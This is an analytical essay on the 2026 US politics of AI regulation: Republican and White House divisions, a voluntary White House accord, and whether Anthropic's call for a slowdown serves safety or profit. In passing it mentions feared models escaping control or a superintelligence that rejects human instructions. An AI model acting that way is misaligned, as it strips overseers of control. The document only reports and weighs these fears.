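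Other Republicans also sought action on AI's risks. Basu (2026) reported in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Josh Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk" and that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed independent government auditors inside AI labs and a federal kill switch. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, wanted guardrails to protect children, workers and national security while making sure that China didn't win, according to ChinaTechNews' *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). These Republicans don't fit the story of a left-wing hoax. Their views are less surprising given that slightly more than half of Republican voters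 thought AI was moving too fast.

Trump's staff were also divided. Officials had spent months preparing an order on government review of new AI models, but in May Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap it. The review would have been voluntary, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn*, which relayed a Politico report. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, later got a slimmer version signed. The Wall Street Journal reported that they and other officials then met almost daily to discuss the risks. By September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick disagreed with them and wanted the federal government not to interfere, according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), which relayed reporting by The Atlantic.

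Nearly all of this comes from anonymous sources who had a side in the dispute, but their accounts agree on what worried the officials. One of them told the Journal that Anthropic's Mythos model was a "red flashing light" because it could help people launch cyberattacks. Bessent feared for the banks. Others worried about power and water utilities and about biological weapons, and the attack on Hugging Face made some of them fear models that nobody controlled. The officials had these concerns well before Coxon's post, and they were clearly not effective altruists.

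Some officials also looked into whether Sacks, whose investment firm has stakes in many AI start-ups, could profit from blocking AI rules. Government ethics officials had made the firm sell some but not all of its AI holdings when he joined the White House. His financial interests, like those of Amodei and Trump, are a reason to check what he says but don't refute it.

### The Democrats' demands and Johnson's answer

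By September 11, four House Democrats had written to Johnson asking him to cancel the coming recess and keep the House in session until it advanced bipartisan safeguards. They cited large cyberattacks and the use of AI to develop biological or chemical weapons, according to NBC Palm Springs' *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Cancel Recess Over AI Safety Concerns* (2026). Anthropic had also reported that month that it stopped several malicious operations, including one linked to Iran that used Claude to suggest targets among American naval forces. Stan (2026) reported in *Action, not vacation* that 107 House Democrats eventually asked for the recess to be canceled.

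They agreed more on the urgency than on what to do. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted a ban on superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a select committee with the power to subpoena witnesses. Obama wanted "a very public conversation". This disagreement is another small piece of evidence against a plot, since a party that had planned the alarm would probably have prepared a bill.

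Johnson replied that companies can regulate themselves. "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down," he said. "If they want to slow it down, they should." Sacks had issued the same challenge. But Johnson's earlier argument against America slowing down alone also applies to companies. He thinks America can't stop because China would overtake it. Similarly, Anthropic can't easily stop because OpenAI would overtake it. A law would at least bind all the American companies at once.

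Johnson's better argument was that Congress didn't yet know enough to write good rules, because "we don't have the latest information" and "we are not in the frontier labs". Shutt reported in *House leaves for break without action on AI, affordability* that moments earlier Johnson had cited a 273-page report from December 2024 as proof that Congress was ready. He was right that Congress lacked current information, since a 2024 report couldn't have covered much about the agents of 2026. But that is a reason for rules that make companies disclose what they know, which Johnson partly accepted. On September 15, he said, "I think you need independent auditors," and asked developers for transparency.

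That put him surprisingly close to Amodei's first step. The remaining dispute was mainly over whether the auditing should be compulsory. The House left for its seven-week campaign break on September 16 without passing anything. Senators didn't expect their own bills to advance either, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The accord of September 29

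On September 29, Trump met the heads of the AI companies at the White House. Hours earlier, Johnson had said he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary (Stan, 2026, *'I hope it's voluntary'*). The companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, 15 days after Trump had written that AI needed no guardrail except a clever president.

Trump also signed an executive order that day telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI of any kind. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order didn't change the legal definition of AI. But it does make the debate harder to follow, because Sanders wants to ban superintelligence and the administration now uses that word for all AI, including software that sorts mail.

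Further details came on December 3. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place. The companies will also choose their own auditors unless the final terms prevent it, and auditors who depend on a client for work have a reason to be lenient.

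Fear of extinction probably explains little of this. Trump had said he had no such fear, and these measures don't slow development or limit how capable a model may be. Safety teams and auditors could look for signs that a model is escaping control, but they could equally spend their time on hackers and leaks.

Security concerns explain more. Officials had been holding meetings about cyberattacks since the spring, and they forced Anthropic to withdraw a model in June, when hardly anyone outside the industry was talking about extinction. But those concerns can't fully account for the timing. Trump rejected stronger measures in May, and in August Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Huang and Musk helped talk him out of an industry-funded regulator that Demis Hassabis of Google had proposed. But by the end of September, the same concerns were producing an agreement.

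Most of what had changed in between was public. Coxon's post had spread, the heads of rival companies had asked for restraint, Republican candidates were breaking ranks, and the election was five weeks away. A voluntary accord let Trump respond to all this without burdening the industry much or conceding that the alarm was justified. But if votes had been the only reason, the White House could have let the matter drop after November 3. Instead, it set deadlines a month later, perhaps because Wiles and Bessent were still worried about the banks.

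## The charge that AI companies want a slowdown for profit

David Sacks accused Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of AI in May 2025, more than a year before Amodei called for a slowdown. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article from the right, quotes his remarks on the All-In podcast. Sacks called widespread job losses and a superintelligence beyond human control "legitimate things to worry about". But he said the hype had reached "a level that there's simply no evidence for", and he suspected an agenda.

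This is the mildest version of the charge and probably the most reasonable. Sacks accepted that the dangers were possible and disputed only how large and how close they were. But weak evidence for a warning doesn't show that the people giving it have an agenda, because people often exaggerate things they sincerely fear.

The dispute soon turned to legislation. In June 2025 Amodei opposed a Republican plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. He called it too blunt and asked for a national rule that would make AI companies disclose how they test their models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. That October Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, published an essay about his fear of what AI was becoming. Sacks replied that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and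 hurting start-ups. Clark's essay is evidence of such a strategy only if he wasn't really afraid.

Sacks and Amodei clashed again in August 2026. The investor Gavin Baker said on All-In that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker's account is hearsay and deserves little weight. Sacks's complaint about a proposed regulator that would test models before release was more substantial. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for licences, and predicted that China would win while American companies waited in line.

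When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks told the companies to go ahead without asking for anything in return. He wrote that they should stop seeking an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel" and stop demanding an approval process that would override product liability. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) also quotes his suggestion that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But antitrust law may forbid such an agreement.

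Others on the right, and some on the left, share Sacks's suspicion. National Review's editors distrusted "early movers" who ask for regulation. On the left, Noah (2026) wrote in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* that Trump was a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but Noah didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

### How a safety rule could raise profits

Suppose a law requires every AI company to spend $50 million a year (an invented figure) on tests, auditors and lawyers. Anthropic was on course in August for $65 billion in annual revenue, so it would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue. A start-up with annual revenue of $200 million would spend 25%.

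Companies that adopt safety practices early also gain if a law later requires them. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and has promised to let evaluators work inside the company. A law requiring both would cost it little extra, while rivals that do neither would have to catch up.

Licensing causes delay as well as expense, since a company has to keep paying its staff while it waits for an agency to approve its model for sale. An agency that favors established companies can also keep newcomers out altogether. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a partisan article, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. Kahn replies that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation and that licensing needn't lead to capture. Aviation supports him on safety but less clearly on competition.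 Two companies make most of the world's large airliners, though the high cost of designing one explains much of that.

An antitrust exemption could be worth more than any of this. Normally a company that slows its research loses customers to one that doesn't, so they all keep spending. If the leading companies could legally slow down together, each could spend less on training and go on selling its present models. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race to build the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch anyway. In September, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as a reason for companies to join, but critics can use it too, because companies also join cartels to protect their commercial advantage.

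Free models may be the biggest commercial threat to Anthropic. In October Meta published a model that anyone can run on two desktop computers. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, argues that such models limit what everyone else can charge, even if few customers switch to them. Townhall therefore names Meta as the competitor that regulation would hurt most. The harm would have to come from a safety test that open models can't pass, since Meta could afford audit fees: it made more than $60 billion in profit last year by Townhall's own figures. Because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, a regulator might forbid companies to publish the most capable ones. Start-ups that now build on free models would then have to pay a company like Anthropic. This is the most plausible way for a well-meant law to make Anthropic money, and it could happen even if the law exempted every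 start-up.

Sacks prefers product liability because a company pays when its product hurts somebody, so the cost grows with the harm, and nobody needs a licence. He fears that an approval process would replace liability, because a company could tell a court that its model had passed the official tests. The European Union is relying on liability too. From December 9 it will apply strict liability to software, so a victim won't have to prove that the maker was careless.

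Liability is limited as a deterrent because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a precaution costs $3 billion and cuts the chance of a $300 billion disaster by two percentage points. It is worth $6 billion to society (2% of $300 billion), so the company ought to take it. But if the company is worth $50 billion, the precaution saves it $1 billion, and liability alone doesn't give it enough reason to pay. Liability also does nothing until somebody has been harmed. Amodei wants to exempt small companies, but the gap between a company's worth and the damage it could do is widest for them.

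### Amodei's five principles and Sacks's reply

In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", which Amodei published on November 30, he proposed five elements for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them:

- risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as at release;
- compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with a power to block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk;
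- the embedded evaluators of his September plan, now compulsory for every frontier company;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a company uses a much more capable model to develop the next ones, except for safety work;
- limits on capability that a company can't exceed until its safety measures have improved to match.

Amodei gave no figures for the last of these and left them to a qualified agency.

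Sacks complained about fixed costs and also replied that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. He seems to have misread it, since it covers only frontier companies. Anthropic had defined the scope more exactly in June, in a proposed framework published alongside Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A business that customises a small model would fall far below these thresholds.

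His point about costs does apply to a company just above the threshold. The hypothetical $50 million bill would take 10% of the revenue of a company that makes $500 million, and such a company is more likely than a tiny start-up to challenge Anthropic. A law could fix this by making the duties grow with a company's size. Sacks would also be right about small models if Congress defined "frontier" loosely or an agency later lowered the threshold, and Amodei can't rule out either.

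Amodei gave Sacks most of what he had asked for on liability. In September, Townhall had pointed out that Amodei's first essay didn't mention it, and guessed this was because liability would cost Anthropic money. In Part 2, Amodei wrote that AI laws should not weaken existing liability, and that simply complying with them "should not protect AI companies" from it. He also wanted states to be free to pass stricter laws. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed on both points. But Amodei wants companies to be liable only when they fail to take reasonable care, which is more lenient than Europe's rule.

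These concessions count against the charge of regulatory capture, because a company that wanted protection would probably offer to accept regulation in exchange for immunity from lawsuits and a ban on state laws. In his published reply, Sacks does not explain why a company seeking regulatory capture would give up both.

Other critics thought the plan too weak. Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and Representative Greg Casar, who wants a ban on superintelligence, answered, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Their exchange suggests a different commercial motive from the one Sacks describes. Democrats' sweeping midterm victories had just made some AI law more likely, and a company that expects a law has good reason to propose one it can accept. That could explain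 some of Part 2, but not Amodei's September essay or Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 the year before.

### What Anthropic delayed

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's account of the delay. Anthropic put off pretraining by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its next model's alignment and the security of the model's weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay could last longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress.

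The products on sale were unaffected, and Anthropic had released two frontier models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three weeks before the essay. Amodei described the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. They include moving staff to safety work, which dozens had already done. More than 100 others were to follow, some from teams that *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes as dedicated to pushing the frontier.

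Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it. But OpenAI, its closest rival, had recently held back training too, so Anthropic probably lost less of its lead than that.

Outsiders also have only the company's word for its original schedule. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether this might be "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that if the claim were false, an insider would blow the whistle. Since its share sale, Anthropic could also face legal trouble for misleading investors. These are good reasons to believe the delay happened, but weaker evidence that it hurt the company. An evaluator with access to the company's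 training plans could settle the matter.

### The share offering

Before Anthropic sold shares in November, some people dismissed Amodei's September essay as "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", one of several readings that Alberto lists in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. They reason that a product frightening enough to need government control must be very powerful, and so worth a lot of money. But investors also worry that the government could block the product. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, says Anthropic repeatedly warned investors before the sale that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of sincerity, but they are also an unusual way to attract investors.

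The second accusation is that Anthropic, having sold the shares, now needs regulation to protect its position. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that the company must keep its place in what is effectively an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Hot Air adds that the sale made everyone involved billions of dollars, and that Amodei wants regulation rather than a halt. This accusation is stronger than the first because new shareholders expect years of high profits, which cheap rivals threaten. Patience noted in October that Anthropic's growth was already slowing.

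Anthropic's shares rose on the day Part 2 came out, by 5% according to CNBC and by more than 10% during trading according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Nobody can tell whether the price rose because investors had recognised a profitable plan. The shares had fallen the week before, and on the day of the rise there were also reports that Anthropic was about to announce something about encryption.

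### Would a frightened company act differently?

Much of what Amodei has done is consistent with either a profit motive or a concern for safety. A company would ask for a law that binds everyone whether it wanted to hold back its rivals or feared that one of them would be careless. The cases that help distinguish the two motives are those where the safer choice is less profitable.

Amodei says that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. He cites SB 53 and SB 1047, which both exempted companies below certain levels of revenue or training cost, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejects claim AI regulation would concentrate power*. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a partisan article, compares his proposals to the American meat inspection law of 1906. The big Chicago meatpackers supported that law,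 which extended inspection to their smaller competitors, and they got the Treasury to pay the inspectors. By contrast, Anthropic's June framework exempts small companies and requires large ones to hire an independent evaluator.

The profit charge is harder for Amodei to rebut when it concerns open models. He supports testing them as they approach the frontier. There is a sound safety reason for this, but it is also the rule most likely to protect Anthropic's prices. An observer can't infer his motive from his support for testing, because someone concerned with either safety or profit would support it.

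Critics have a fair point about evaluators. Sacks says that METR, which Amodei named as a suitable evaluator, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. METR has still published findings unfavorable to Anthropic, but a company that chose its own inspectors would have captured its regulator. Mowshowitz, who wants much stricter rules than Sacks does, says the companies have not given evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

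Rivals' support for a slowdown is poor evidence either way. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12. On the day of Part 2, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a global pact to keep humans in control, according to VandeHei and Allen. Companies that compete this fiercely wouldn't normally help the leader, so perhaps they are all frightened. But they would also belong to the cartel. Support from a start-up that expected to lose money under the plan would be more convincing.

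Sacks's favourite argument is that a frightened company would stop. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, used rough numbers to explain why it might not. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if someone else does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance by 20 percentage points. Suppose also that the chance would rise to 90% if everybody slowed down (a figure added here to complete the example). The company should then keep racing while asking for a law to slow everyone, including itself. Anthropic has done this, and Sacks treats it as proof of bad faith.

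The weak spot in the argument is the gap between 80% and 60%. Anthropic has to believe that it is much more careful than its rivals, which is a very convenient belief for a company, and its rivals presumably think the same about themselves. If the true figure were 70% for all of them, Anthropic's racing would gain nothing for safety and might speed up the race. The coordination problem also can't excuse everything, since a company that can't stop altogether may still be able to pause for six weeks.

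Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. He didn't say what would change his mind, and Mowshowitz complained that he gave no reason to think he would notice. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI already believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. A promise to stop would be much better evidence of fear if it included a specific trigger, such as a model escaping from a secure test.

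Critics can't easily accuse Anthropic of being both a doomsday cult and a would-be monopolist, because a doomsday cult would have little use for a monopoly. Sacks himself takes some of the danger seriously, which suggests that Amodei could do so without an ulterior motive too. In remarks that Freedom Bunker quotes, Sacks says his biggest worry is that a company will train a superintelligence to think of itself as "a new species", free to reject human instructions, which he calls "a recipe for Frankenstein".

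The motives are probably mixed. Amodei may well fear AI and also believe that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead. Safety also helps the company hire. He has written that many recruits join because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Anthropic's proposals could come to favour its own interests without anyone there lying, particularly on open models and the choice of evaluators.

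Congress could guard against that drift without determining Amodei's motives. It could write the exemptions for small companies into the law, bar evaluators with ties to the companies they inspect, and have an agency without such ties decide when an open model is too dangerous to publish. None of these measures would reduce safety, so if Anthropic lobbied against them, Sacks would have better evidence for his charge than he has now.
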